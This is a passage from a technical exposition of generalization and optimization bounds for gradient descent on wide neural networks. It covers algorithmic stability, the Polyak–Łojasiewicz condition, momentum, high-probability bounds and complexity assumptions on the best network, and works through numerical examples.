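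Lei and colleagues argue that a failure of this condition does no harm. If some step has a risk below L(W_λ), its excess risk is at most L(W_λ) − L(W*), which is part of the approximation error and already small. This is a fair argument, but it shows only that a good network exists somewhere along the run, whereas the theorem concerns the network at the last step. They also point out that the condition is unnecessary if W* lies within a fixed distance of the start, because the proof can then use W* itself as the comparison network, and no network has a lower population risk than W*.

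Wang and colleagues remove the condition in general with nearly the same observation. They keep W_λ as the comparator but note that L(W_s) ≥ L(W*) at every step, so

L(W_λ) − L(W_s) ≤ L(W_λ) − L(W*)

The middle term no longer vanishes, but it adds at most 2ηT · (L(W_λ) − L(W*)) to the bound on the squared distance. If W* lies at distance D from the start, the approximation error is at most D²/(2ηT), so the extra term is at most D². If W* is farther away, the extra term can grow with the horizon, but the resulting error in the training loss stays of the same order as the approximation error if the network is wide enough.

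For a general scaling exponent c, that width is of order (ηT)^(3/(2c)), which is (ηT)^3 at c = ½ and (ηT)^(3/2) at c = 1. The reduction in width is smaller than these exponents suggest, because a larger c also calls for a longer horizon. Weights that move by √(2C_0ηT) change the output by at most order m^(½−c)√(ηT). For the output to change by a fixed amount, the horizon must be at least of order m^(2c−1), while the width condition keeps it below m^(2c/3). Both conditions can hold only for c up to ¾. Wang and colleagues reach the same limit by another calculation and say that beyond it their conditions restrict which functions very wide networks can represent.

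The limit may come from the proof rather than the networks. To bound the optimization error, Wang and colleagues multiply the whole residual by √(ηT), although only the part due to movement grows with the horizon. Their stability bound keeps the two parts separate, and a width of order ηT is enough there at c = 1.

### Stochastic gradient descent

A stochastic step follows the gradient of one example, so it can raise the training loss. The descent inequality may then not hold, and the bound on the distance travelled depends on it. Lei and colleagues instead bound the distance by induction over the steps. For a smooth, nonnegative loss, the squared gradient norm on an example is at most 2ρ times the loss on it, so a step that starts from a small loss is short. They show that each step adds at most 2ηC_0 to the squared distance from W_0, apart from a curvature term. If m is at least a constant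 times (ηT)³, the sum of the curvature terms is no larger than the sum of the other terms, and the weights stay within 2√(C_0ηT) of W_0, which is √2 times the bound for full gradient descent.

The bound on the training loss applies to the average over all steps, since the last step may not be the best. It has one more term than the convex bound, equal to ρη times the average training loss, which comes from the randomness of the steps. With ρ = 1.78, a step size η of 0.1 and an average loss of 0.05, this term is about 0.009. Longer training does not remove it, so the step size has to shrink as the sample grows unless the training loss goes to zero.

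### The older route through the kernel matrix

Earlier proofs that gradient descent fits the training data did not rely on near-convexity. They used the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is large. If the lowest possible training loss is zero, it reads

‖∇L_S(W)‖² ≥ 2γ L_S(W)

for some γ > 0. Inserted into the descent inequality, it shows that each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηγ. The loss then falls exponentially, much faster than the 1/(ηT) of the convex argument.

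For a network, γ comes from the tangent kernel. Let r be the list of the n residuals, and let K be the n × n matrix whose entry for examples i and j is ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j)/n. Since ∇L_S is the average of r_i ∇f(x_i), its squared length is rᵀKr/n. Because ‖r‖²/n = 2L_S(W), this is at least 2L_S(W) times the smallest eigenvalue of K, so the condition holds with γ equal to that eigenvalue. For it to hold throughout training, K must not change much, and the proofs ensure this by letting the width grow as a power of n. The proofs also need random starting weights to keep the smallest eigenvalue above zero.

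The smallest eigenvalue is a pessimistic measure of how easy the data are to fit. If two examples have the same input, their rows in K are identical and the eigenvalue is zero, however easy the other examples are. Richards and Kuzborskij report from earlier work that the smallest eigenvalue is of order d/n for typical random inputs. With 1,000 examples in 20 dimensions, this is 0.02, ignoring constants, so the loss falls by a factor of e for every 50 units of the horizon.

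The newer bound also depends on the labels, through its minimum over networks. To bound this minimum, Richards and Kuzborskij use the network whose linear approximation at W_0 fits the training data with the smallest change in the weights. If the untrained network outputs zero, the squared change is yᵀ(nK)⁻¹y, where y is the list of labels. For the worst possible labels this equals their mean square divided by the smallest eigenvalue of K, or about 50 in the example if the mean square is 1. Labels that align with the eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues need a much smaller change, which makes the bound on the training loss smaller.

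The Polyak–Łojasiewicz approach works less well for bounding the excess risk. Stability proofs based on the condition bound the generalization error by a constant times (ρ/γ)/n, where ρ/γ is the condition number. With γ of order d/n and ρ of order 1, the condition number is of order n/d, so the bound is of order 1/d and does not improve with more data. In 20 dimensions, ignoring the constant, it is 0.05 for both 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

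The problem remains when the inputs have bounded length. The n eigenvalues of K add up to the average of ‖∇f(x_i)‖², which at kernel scaling is at most C_x²B′², so the smallest eigenvalue is at most C_x²B′²/n. Since the formula for ρ gives a value of at least C_x²B′², the condition number is at least n, and the bound on the generalization error cannot fall below a constant.

Shrinking the step size like 1/t controls the generalization error without this condition, but it increases the optimization error. The horizon after T steps is only about ln T, so a million steps give a horizon of 14. In the example with 20 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the exponential rate then guarantees only that the training loss falls by at least about a quarter.

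## Why does longer training widen the gap between training and test error?

In the one-weight example, an exact formula shows that the generalization error rises with the horizon. No such formula exists for a neural network, so theorists measure how much a single training example affects the trained weights. If removing one house from the data would barely change the trained network, the network cannot have memorised that house's price, and its error on that house should be close to its error on new houses. But gradient descent uses every example at every step, so the influence of a single example can build up as training goes on.

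### Replacing one example

Let the sample S consist of z_1, …, z_n, where z_i is the pair (x_i, y_i). Draw n more examples z_1′, …, z_n′ from the same distribution, and let S^(i) be the sample S with z_i′ in place of z_i. Run gradient descent on S and on S^(i) from the same starting weights, with the same step size and number of steps, and call the results W_T and W_T^(i). If ℓ(W; z) is the loss of the network W on the single example z, then

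E[L(W_T) − L_S(W_T)] = (1/n) Σ_i E[ℓ(W_T^(i); z_i) − ℓ(W_T; z_i)]

This identity is exact for any training method. Because z_i is not in S^(i), the loss of W_T^(i) on z_i equals the population risk on average. The average of ℓ(W_T; z_i) over i is the training loss by definition. In the one-weight example, the replacement shifts the trained weight by (1 − 0.9^T)(y_i′ − y_i)/10, so the right-hand side is 0.4 · (1 − 0.9^T), which agrees with the earlier formula.

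Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used this identity in *Train faster, generalize better* to study stochastic gradient descent. They bounded the expected generalization error by the uniform stability, which is the largest change in the loss on any example, over all possible samples, when one training example changes. To bound the change in loss in terms of the change in weights, they assumed that the slope of the loss is at most some constant G everywhere. The squared loss violates this assumption because its slope grows with the error.

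Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the assumption by averaging over samples and measuring the distance between the weights. Their quantity, on-average stability, is the Δ_T in

Δ_T² = (1/n) Σ_i E‖W_T − W_T^(i)‖²

If the loss on every example is nonnegative and smooth with constant ρ, their lemma gives

E[L(W_T) − L_S(W_T)] ≤ (ρ/2)Δ_T² + Δ_T · √(2ρ E[L_S(W_T)])

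The proof starts from smoothness, which bounds the change in the loss on z_i between W_T and W_T^(i) by ‖∇ℓ(W_T; z_i)‖ times the distance between them, plus ρ/2 times the squared distance. The gradient of a nonnegative smooth loss satisfies ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2ρℓ, because otherwise a gradient descent step of size 1/ρ would take the loss below zero. Substituting this into the first bound and averaging over i with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the lemma.

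In the one-weight example, ρ is 1. After 10 steps, Δ_T is 0.184 and the expected training loss is 1.885, so the lemma bounds the generalization error by 0.375. The true generalization error is 0.261.

The bound depends strongly on the training loss in its second term. With ρ = 1 and Δ_T = 0.1, the bound is 0.050 at a training loss of 0.1 but only 0.005 at a training loss of zero. Lei and Ying point out that uniform stability offers no such improvement, because it bounds the generalization error by the worst-case change in loss, however well the model fits.

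### Convex losses keep the two runs together

We still need to bound the distance between the two runs. The two samples differ only in the i-th of their n examples. At each step, the n − 1 shared examples move both runs by the same rule, applied at two different points, while the i-th example moves them by unrelated amounts, each scaled by η/n.

For a convex loss, a step on the shared examples never increases the distance. Let g be their part of the training loss, and let W and W′ be the current weights of the two runs. Expanding the square gives

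‖(W − η∇g(W)) − (W′ − η∇g(W′))‖² = ‖W − W′‖² − 2η(W − W′) · (∇g(W) − ∇g(W′)) + η²‖∇g(W) − ∇g(W′)‖²

For a convex function that is smooth with constant ρ, the inner product in the middle term is at least ‖∇g(W) − ∇g(W′)‖²/ρ, a property called co-coercivity. The last two terms therefore add up to at most −η(2/ρ − η)‖∇g(W) − ∇g(W′)‖², which is at most zero when η ≤ 2/ρ. In one dimension, the slope of a convex function increases from left to right, so a gradient step pushes the run on the right more strongly to the left. The limit on the step size keeps the runs from jumping so far past each other that they end up farther apart.

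Only the differing example can therefore separate the runs:

‖W_{t+1} − W_{t+1}^(i)‖ ≤ ‖W_t − W_t^(i)‖ + (η/n)(‖∇ℓ(W_t; z_i)‖ + ‖∇ℓ(W_t^(i); z_i′)‖)

If no slope exceeds G, the distance after T steps is at most 2GηT/n, and the generalization error is at most 2G²ηT/n. With G = 1, ηT = 100 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.02. Hardt and colleagues prove the same bound for stochastic gradient descent, which picks the differing example with probability only 1/n at each step but then takes a full step of size η on it.

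The squared loss has no such G, but the inequality ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2ρℓ can replace it. Squaring the sum of the gradients over T steps and averaging over i gives

Δ_T² ≤ (8ρη²T/n²) Σ_t E[L_S(W_t)]

If the training loss stays near a constant, Δ_T grows in proportion to ηT/n, and so does the bound on the generalization error.

Some convex losses do drive the runs apart at this speed. If the slope is the same everywhere, the shared examples move both runs identically, and the differing example adds the same separation at every step. In the one-weight example, though, each step on the shared examples shrinks the distance by about a tenth, so the distance levels off and the generalization error stops growing at 0.400. The loss there is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and Hardt and colleagues prove that training on such losses stays stable however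 long it lasts. A bound that grows linearly with training time therefore does not mean that the gap itself always grows.

### Why a general non-convex loss is harder

On a non-convex loss, gradient descent can push two nearby points apart. For example, points on opposite sides of a ridge move in opposite directions. Smoothness ensures that the two gradients differ by at most ρ times the distance between the points, so a step of size η multiplies that distance by at most 1 + ηρ. With ρ = 1 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the product of these factors is about 10^43, which is too large for any realistic sample size to offset.

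Hardt and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by using step sizes that shrink like 1/t. If step t has size γ/t, the product of the factors is at most about T^q, with q = γρ, because the sum of 1/t over T steps is close to ln T. They also use the fact that the two runs of stochastic gradient descent are identical until the method first picks the differing example, which happens within the first t_0 steps with probability at most t_0/n. The steps are therefore usually small by the time the runs start to separate.

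Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and its slope never exceeds G. Either the method picks the differing example within the first t_0 steps, which adds at most t_0/n to the bound, or the runs separate only afterwards. Summing the later contributions gives

generalization error ≲ t_0/n + (2G²/(ρn)) · (T/t_0)^q

Since t_0 appears only in the proof, we can choose it to balance the two terms, which gives a bound of order T^(q/(1+q))/n. With q = ½, 10,000 examples and 100,000 steps, this is about 0.005, ignoring constants. The bound goes to zero as n grows, as long as T grows more slowly than n^(1+1/q), which allows many passes over the data.

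The drawback is slow training, because the horizon grows only like ln T. With ρ = 1 and q = ½, reaching a horizon of 100 would take more than 10^86 steps, while a constant step size of 0.1 reaches it in 1,000 steps. Richards and Kuzborskij point out that the resulting bound on the population risk of a wide network is vacuous, even though the generalization error is small.

### The recursion for wide networks

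A wide network allows constant step sizes because, by the Hessian calculation in the previous section, its loss is nearly convex. The property that keeps convex runs together therefore survives with a small error. Richards and Kuzborskij derived a recursion from it, which Lei and colleagues later sharpened:

‖W_{t+1} − W_{t+1}^(i)‖² ≤ (1 + p)/(1 − 2ηε_t) · ‖W_t − W_t^(i)‖² + (2(1 + 1/p)η²/n²) · (‖∇ℓ(W_t; z_i)‖² + ‖∇ℓ(W_t^(i); z_i′)‖²)

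Here ε_t is the size of the most negative curvature between the two runs, which at kernel scaling is of order (1 + ‖W_t − W_t^(i)‖)/√m. The number p > 0 comes from the inequality (a + b)² ≤ (1 + p)a² + (1 + 1/p)b², which separates the shared examples from the differing one. When ε_t = 0, the recursion is the same as for a convex loss.

The expansion factor must stay bounded over the whole run. Setting p = 1/t keeps the product of the factors 1 + p to at most (1 + 1/t)^t, which is less than e ≈ 2.718. If 2ηε_t is at most 1/(t + 1) at every step, the product of the factors 1/(1 − 2ηε_t) is also at most e. The squared distance then grows by a factor of at most e² over the run, apart from what the differing example adds.

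This needs a network wide enough that ε_t is at most of order 1/(ηT). Since ε_t depends on the distance between the runs, a tighter bound on that distance allows a narrower network. Richards and Kuzborskij note that each run stays within order √(ηT) of the start, so the distance between the runs is at most of the same order, and the width has to be of order (ηT)³. Lei and colleagues use induction instead. If the runs are close at step t, the curvature between them is small, so they remain close at step t + 1. This gives a distance of at most order (ηT)^(3/2)/n. For ηT = 100 and 10,000 examples, the distance bound falls from about 10 to about 0.1, ignoring constants.

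The width condition for stability then becomes

m ≳ (ηT)² + (ηT)⁵/n²

In the same example, this requires about 10,000 hidden units instead of a million. The full excess risk bound still requires a width of order (ηT)³ because of the optimization error.

With a million units, little non-convexity is left. Ignoring constants, the curvature between the runs is no lower than about −0.001, and over a horizon of 100 the factors 1/(1 − 2ηε_t) multiply to about 1.25. For a general non-convex loss with ρ = 1 and small steps, the squared distance between the runs could grow by a factor of about e^200 over the same horizon.

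To finish, unroll the recursion and replace the squared gradients by 2ρ times the losses. Averaged over samples, the losses on z_i and z_i′ are equal by symmetry, which gives

Δ_t² ≤ (8e²ρη²t/n²) Σ_j E[L_S(W_j)], with j running from 0 to t − 1.

This is the convex bound multiplied by e². Inserting it into the lemma, and using the fact that the training loss never rises under gradient descent, Lei and colleagues obtain

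E[L(W_t) − L_S(W_t)] ≤ (4e²η²ρ²t/n² + 4eηρ/n) Σ_j E[L_S(W_j)]

The bound equals 4x(1 + x) times the average training loss over the run, where x = eρηt/n. For ρ = 1, ηt = 100 and n = 10,000, x is 0.027. If the average training loss is 0.1, the generalization error is at most about 0.011.

### The effect of a small training loss

The generalization bound is proportional to the average training loss, so it is smaller for a network that fits its data quickly than for one that fits slowly over the same horizon. The table keeps ρ = 1 and n = 10,000 and assumes the network is wide enough at every horizon.

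| Horizon ηt | Bound if the average training loss stays at 0.1 | Bound if the average training loss is 10/(ηt) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.040 |

If the average loss stays constant, the bound grows in proportion to the horizon at first, then faster once x is no longer small. If the loss falls during training, the bound hardly changes until the horizon approaches the number of examples. An example that the network already fits has a small gradient, so replacing it changes the remaining steps very little.

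Richards and Kuzborskij express the same effect in terms of the distance R from initialization to a network that fits every training example exactly. If such a network exists, the average training loss is at most of order R²/(ηT). This cancels the factor of ηT in the generalization bound, so the generalization error is at most of order R²/n when ηT is at most n.

Whether R²/n is small depends on the labels. If they follow a simple function without noise, R may stay bounded as n grows. Fitting independent noise exactly, however, takes a squared distance R² of at least order n in the linear approximation at initialization, because the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K average at most order 1/n. R²/n then does not shrink as the sample grows. For noisy data, the bound stays small only if training stops before the network has fitted the noise, so the choice of horizon is a trade-off.

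Wang and colleagues prove the same inequality for any scaling exponent c between ½ and 1. For a fixed training horizon, their bound shrinks with width whenever c exceeds ½, because ρ shrinks. But a larger c also requires a longer horizon, over which the product ρηt no longer shrinks.

For stochastic gradient descent, Lei and colleagues obtain a bound on Δ_t² in which the factor t/n² becomes t/n² + 1/n. The extra 1/n comes from random sampling, since a short run may never pick the differing example or may take a full step on it. The two terms are equal after one pass over the data. For 10,000 steps of size 0.01 in the example above, again with a final training loss of 0.1, the bound on the generalization error is about 0.016, compared with 0.011 for full gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent computes 10,000 example gradients in that run, while full gradient descent computes 100 million.

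### Larger steps for homogeneous networks

The wide-network result covers smooth activations and two or three layers. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui et al., 2026) also covers ReLU networks, and its generalization bound needs no convexity-like property. A network is homogeneous of degree H if multiplying all its weights by a positive number k multiplies its output by k^H. For example, a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases has H = 3. In two-class classification only the sign of the output matters, so a homogeneous network's prediction depends on the direction of its weight vector but not on the vector's length.

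The proof tracks only the direction of the weights w_t. A step of size η_t on the weights changes their direction like a step of size η_t‖w_t‖^(H−2), which is η_t‖w_t‖ for H = 3. The paper uses the loss max(0, −y·f(x)), which falls when the outputs shrink, so training tends to shorten the weight vector if label noise keeps some predictions wrong. When the vector's length falls like 1/√t, a step of order 1/√t changes the direction only as much as a step of order 1/t would. The stability argument of Hardt and colleagues then applies to the direction, even though the steps on the weights are much larger.

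Training can be much slower with step sizes of order 1/t than with larger ones. Under further conditions, including a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, Ma and colleagues prove that the excess training loss falls like a power of the number of steps T with the larger step sizes, but like the same power of ln T for some schedules of order 1/t. If the power is ½, a million steps reduce the excess to 0.001 of its starting value with the larger step sizes and to 0.27 with those 1/t schedules.

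Their experiments support this. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on the image dataset CIFAR-10 with both schedules. Steps of order 1/√t gave faster training and better test accuracy than steps of order 1/t, presumably because the network learned less with the 1/t schedule, even though that schedule has the stronger classical stability guarantee. In a second experiment, with a three-layer ReLU network, steps of order 1/(t‖w_t‖) reached about the same training accuracy as steps of order 1/√t, which supports the explanation based on the length of the weights.

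The theorem covers fewer cases than the experiments. It assumes that the training loss of the normalised weights never falls below half the lowest population loss that any normalised weights can achieve, which excludes networks that fit noisy labels exactly. For a smooth loss, the bound after T training steps on n examples is of order T^(s/(s+1))/n, where the constant s is at least 4 by definition. The bound therefore goes to zero as n grows only if the number of passes over the data grows more slowly than n^(1/4), which is about 15 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

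### Momentum

Practitioners often add momentum to stochastic gradient descent. Polyak's version multiplies the running sum of past gradients by a weight β below 1 before adding the new gradient. Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training but harm generalization. Some loss of stability is plausible, because with β = 0.9 each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would in a plain step with the same learning rate.

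*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (May 2026) shows that, for smooth convex losses and any fixed momentum parameter β, the stability bound matches the one for plain stochastic gradient descent up to a factor of order 1/(1 − β)^(3/2). With suitable step sizes, the excess risk still falls like 1/√n. The factor is about 32 at β = 0.9 and 1,000 at β = 0.99, which can make the bound useless at realistic sample sizes even though the rate is unchanged. The result covers both Polyak's and Nesterov's momentum and does not assume bounded slopes. It does not cover neural networks, for which one would have to control the negative curvature along a path with momentum.

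### Unlucky samples

On-average stability bounds only an average over samples. For bounds that hold with high probability, researchers usually start from uniform stability. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and M, and that replacing one training example changes the loss on any example by at most γ. The expected generalization error is then at most γ. In 2002 Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of order

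γ√(n log(1/δ)) + M√(log(1/δ)/n)

The factor √n makes the first term large. For γ = 0.01, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the term is about 2.1, which is too large to be informative for a loss below 1. By 2020, Bousquet and co-authors had replaced this term with γ log n · log(1/δ), about 0.42 in the same example, and asked whether the factor log n was necessary. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026) shows that it is not. The paper reduces the term to γ log(1/δ), about 0.046, and constructs learning problems showing that this is the best possible up to constant factors. The other term, from ordinary sampling error, is 0.021 for M = 1. All these figures omit constant factors.

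The new theorem does not yet make the wide-network bound reliable for every sample. Lei and colleagues bound the distance between the two runs on every sample by order (ηT)^(3/2)/n. But the slope of the loss can be of order √(ηT) in the worst case, so γ is of order (ηT)²/n. With 10,000 examples and a horizon of 100, (ηT)²/n is 1, the same order as the loss at the start of training. The useful bound of 0.011 at this horizon comes from averaging over samples, which brings the small training losses into the calculation.

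## What does the complexity assumption on the best network say?

The bounds on the training loss and on the approximation error both contain the squared distance from the starting weights to some good network, divided by the horizon. If good networks exist only very far from the start, these terms stay large at every horizon the theory allows. A complexity assumption rules this out. It comes in three forms:

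- a distance bound, ‖W* − W_0‖ ≤ D, where D does not grow with the sample size or the width;
- a regularity assumption, used by Lei and colleagues, that the approximation error at penalty λ is at most c_α λ^α, for some constant c_α and an exponent α between 0 and 1;
- a norm bound, ‖W*‖ ≤ m^(1/2−μ), which Richards and Rabbat introduced and Wang and colleagues adopted.

### From a distance to an exponent

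Since the approximation error is a minimum over networks, inserting W* into the penalised risk gives an upper bound. The two copies of L(W*) cancel, which leaves

approximation error ≤ (λ/2)‖W* − W_0‖² = ‖W* − W_0‖²/(2ηT).

So a distance bound implies the regularity assumption with α = 1 and c_α = D²/2. For D = 5, the approximation error is at most 0.125 at a horizon of 100 and 0.0125 at a horizon of 1,000.

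The exponent cannot exceed 1 unless the starting weights are optimal. For each fixed W, the penalised risk is a straight line in λ, so its minimum over W is concave in λ. A concave function that is zero at λ = 0 loses at most half its value when λ halves, so the approximation error cannot shrink faster than λ.

An exponent below 1 allows the comparator to drift away as training goes on. Since the penalty is part of the approximation error, the regularity assumption implies

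‖W_λ − W_0‖² ≤ 2c_α (ηT)^(1−α).

With α = 1, the comparators stay within a fixed distance of the initialization. At a fixed width, they therefore approach a best network that also lies within that distance, so α = 1 is equivalent to the distance bound. With α = ½, the squared distance can grow like √(ηT).

By this equivalence, if W* exists, as Lei and colleagues assume, then α = 1 holds at each fixed width, though the constant may be very large. The exponent is informative only because the theorems let the width grow with the sample size, so the same c_α must work for all widths.

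The exponent also matters when no finite weights attain the minimum. Suppose a network has one tanh unit and one weight, tanh(wx), with x uniform on [−1, 1], and the label is the sign of x. The fit keeps improving as w grows, with a population risk of about 0.193/w for large w. No finite W* exists, so the distance bound and the norm bound do not apply. But minimising 0.193/w + (λ/2)w² gives an approximation error of about 0.50·λ^(1/3) when w starts at zero, so the regularity assumption holds with α = ⅓. A horizon of 1,000 gives an approximation error of 0.050, and reducing it tenfold requires a horizon of a million.

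### Where the exponent comes from

Lei and colleagues took the regularity assumption from kernel learning. A kernel defines a space of functions and a norm that measures a function's roughness. Kernel methods penalise the squared norm of the function instead of the squared distance of the weights, and analysts commonly assume that the resulting approximation error is O(λ^α), where α describes how smooth the regression function is relative to the kernel.

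For example, suppose that the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and that the squared norm of a function is the integral of its squared slope. Let the regression function be 0 on the left half and 1 on the right half. It lies outside the space, because a jump has infinite slope, but a ramp of width δ can replace the jump. The ramp costs δ/24 in risk and λ/(2δ) in penalty. The best width is √(12λ), and the total is about 0.29·√λ, so α = ½. A regression function with a finite norm D gives α = 1, by the same insertion argument as for W*. (The source condition is a sharper way to grade smoothness, and proofs of faster rates use it.)

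The analogy is imperfect because a network gains weights as it gets wider, and the benchmark L(W*) changes with its width. The kernel's function space stays the same as the sample grows, so α is a property of the regression function and the kernel.

### Richards and Rabbat's use of a small norm

If a network's norm equals the bound m^(1/2−μ) and is spread evenly over its m units, each unit's weight vector has length m^(−μ).

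| μ | Largest norm of W* with 10,000 units | Length of each unit's weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| ¼ | 10 | 0.1 |
| ½ | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

At μ = ½ the bound doesn't depend on the width, so for a network that starts at zero it amounts to a bound on the distance from initialization.

Richards and Rabbat needed this assumption because their proof adds the penalty ε‖W − W_0‖², where W is the comparison network, to a training loss whose curvature is never below −ε. At each step, the curvature term (ε/2)‖W − W_t‖² is at most ε‖W − W_0‖² + ε‖W_t − W_0‖². The first term is the penalty at W, and the second, averaged over the run, is at most ε·ηT times the largest possible drop in the training loss.

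They choose W to be W_ε, the minimiser of the penalised training loss. If the slope of the loss is at most G, the excess risk at a random step of the run is then at most the sum of

- (2G²ηT/n) · exp(ηTε/(1 − 2ηε)), for generalization;
- E‖W_ε − W_0‖²/(2ηT), for optimization;
- ε · (ηT · E[L_S(W_0) − min L_S] + ‖W* − W_0‖²), for approximation.

The term ε‖W* − W_0‖² is a bias that more training does not remove. It is small only if the distance from W_0 to some minimiser of the population risk is small compared with 1/√ε. The three terms are about 0.020, 0.125 and 0.009 when G = 1, ε = 0.0001, both distances are 5, there are 10,000 examples, the horizon is 100 and the starting loss is 0.69 (the logistic loss of a network that outputs zero).

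### The objection to the bound

Wang and colleagues object that the assumption does not keep W_ε close to W_0. It constrains W*, while W_ε depends on the sample and may be far from W_0 because it fits noise in the labels. In general, the penalty at W_ε is only guaranteed to be no larger than the starting loss, so ‖W_ε − W_0‖² can be as large as L_S(W_0)/ε. In the example, this would allow a distance of 83 instead of 5, and the optimization term could rise from 0.125 to about 35.

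A better choice of horizon does not help. Let x = ε·ηT, and suppose that some network fits the training data exactly. The optimization term can then be as large as L_S(W_0)/(2x), and the approximation term is at least x·L_S(W_0). In this worst case, their sum is at least 1.41 times the starting loss for every x, so the bound is worse than the loss of the untrained network.

The objection is correct for the theorem as stated, but the problem comes from the choice of W_ε, which is easy to change. A more general proposition in the appendix of Richards and Rabbat allows any comparison network. With W* in place of W_ε, the optimization term becomes ‖W* − W_0‖²/(2ηT), which the distance bound controls. The excess risk bound then vanishes when the horizon grows more slowly than n and ε shrinks faster than 1/(ηT). Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing with W_λ, which likewise does not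 depend on the sample.

A second difficulty appears when both layers are trained. Richards and Rabbat measure what a network can express by its total weight, which is the sum of |a_k|·‖w_k‖ over the units, divided by m^c. With ε of order m^(−c), the bias is of order (‖W*‖² + ‖a*‖²)/m^c, where a* is the vector of the best network's output weights. The best network's total weight is at most this quantity, so if the bias is small, the network's output is almost constant. Richards and Rabbat fix this in the appendix by replacing the quadratic penalty with one that follows the structure of the Hessian.

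### A zero start and a fixed teacher

Even when only the hidden layer is trained, a norm measured from zero restricts the best network severely. Expand each unit around zero: σ(w_k · x) equals σ(0) + σ′(0) w_k · x, up to an error of at most (B″/2)(w_k · x)². Summed over the units, the whole network differs from a constant plus a linear function of x by at most

m^(−c) · (B″C_x²/2) · ‖W‖².

For 10,000 tanh units, kernel scaling, inputs of length at most 1 and ‖W‖ = 1, the difference is below 0.004. Under the norm bound, it vanishes with width whenever μ exceeds (1 − c)/2. Richards and Rabbat need the same condition for their bias to vanish from a zero start, and Wang and colleagues need an even larger μ for their rates. So where these results apply, the best network approaches a linear function of the input as the width grows.

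A teacher network shows what this excludes. Suppose the labels come from a single unit, tanh(u · x), with ‖u‖ = 3. A student network with 10,000 units and kernel scaling divides its output by 100, so it can reproduce the teacher by setting the weights of 100 units to u and the rest to zero, which gives a squared norm of 900. In general the squared norm of this student is m^c‖u‖². By the inequality above, no student that reproduces the teacher has a squared norm of smaller order, because the teacher is not linear. The norm bound then holds only up to μ = (1 − c)/2, and at that value the bias no longer vanishes.

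Longer training does not solve the problem. Reducing 900/(2ηT) to 0.1 means training to ηT = 4,500. The optimization bound then requires a width of order (ηT)³, about 9·10^10, and at that width the student's squared norm is 2.7 million.

Gradient descent from zero fails on this teacher. Hidden units with the same output sign keep identical weights, and in a tanh network with equally many signs of each kind, the weights of the −1 units are the negatives of those of the +1 units. The network therefore computes m^(1−c)·tanh(v · x) for a single vector v at any width m. With 10,000 units and kernel scaling, this is 100·tanh(v · x), which differs from a linear function by about 0.00003 for outputs around 1. In their experiments, Richards and Rabbat also started the hidden layer at zero, but they drew the output weights at random and trained both layers, which makes the units differ.

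### A random start and a target in the kernel's space

Random starting weights make nonlinear functions much cheaper to reach. At kernel scaling, let unit k move from its starting weights w_k by a_k h(w_k)/√m, where h is some fixed function that returns a vector. The squared distance moved is the average of ‖h(w_k)‖² over the units. The output changes by approximately

(1/m) Σ_k σ′(w_k · x) h(w_k) · x.

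Neither quantity grows with the width. In the infinite-width limit, functions of this form make up the function space of the neural tangent kernel, and a function's squared kernel norm is the smallest average of ‖h‖² that produces it. If the weights start at zero, σ′(w_k · x) equals σ′(0) for every unit, so the space contains only linear functions.

If the regression function has kernel norm D and the untrained network outputs zero, some network at a distance of about D from initialisation has risk close to the noise floor. The approximation error is then at most about D²/(2ηT), plus a term of order 1/m, so α is effectively 1 even if the exact minimiser W* is far away.

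The norm bound does not cover this case because it limits the distance from zero rather than from the starting weights W_0. With 10,000 units, 20 inputs and standard normal starting weights, ‖W_0‖ is about 447, so a best network of norm 30 is at least 417 away from W_0. Wang and colleagues treat ‖W_0‖ as a constant, which requires starting weights that shrink with width and is close to starting from zero. The regularity assumption of Lei and colleagues avoids this problem by using the distance from W_0.

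Richards and Kuzborskij let W* be "constant in n", but their width grows with n, so W* is a different, larger network at each sample size. Only its distance from initialization can stay constant, and whether it does depends on how far the weights must move to represent the function. The copied teacher computes the same function at every width, but its squared distance from zero grows like √m.

### The interpolating network nearest the start

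For labels without noise, Richards and Kuzborskij replace W* with the network closest to W_0 among those that fit every training example exactly. Its distance from W_0 is R, which also appears in their generalization bound. For a horizon of at most n and a sufficiently wide network, the expected population risk is at most of order E[R²]/(ηT). They conclude that gradient descent can learn targets for which this ratio goes to zero as n grows.

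The condition is weaker than a bound on the distance ‖W* − W_0‖. If the best network has zero risk, it fits every sample, so R is at most this distance. On a small sample, R may be much smaller, because a few examples are easy to fit.

Richards and Kuzborskij relate R to the kernel through Q = yᵀ(nK)⁻¹y, the smallest squared weight change with which the network's linear approximation at the start fits the labels. In a wide network, R² is at most about Q. Arora and co-authors showed in 2019 that, without label noise, the risk after long enough training is at most of order √(Q/n). Richards and Kuzborskij obtain Q/n, up to logarithmic factors, with ηT = n and a random start. For Q = 10 and 1,000 examples, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their result bounds the average over samples, while the earlier one holds with high probability.

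If the regression function lies in the kernel's space with norm D, then Q is at most D², because the regression function itself fits noise-free labels, so the smallest norm of any fit is at most D. Richards and Kuzborskij leave open what the smallest distance is for a teacher network.

### What the assumption leaves out

All three forms compare networks with W*, so they don't limit the gap between W* and the regression function. In the coin-flip example, the best tanh network can have all its weights at zero. If gradient descent also starts at zero, the distance to W* is 0, the norm bound holds for every μ, and the approximation error is 0 at every horizon, even though the risk of W* is 0.125 above the noise floor. A kernel assumption on the regression function would fail here, so it is more informative than the assumption on W*.

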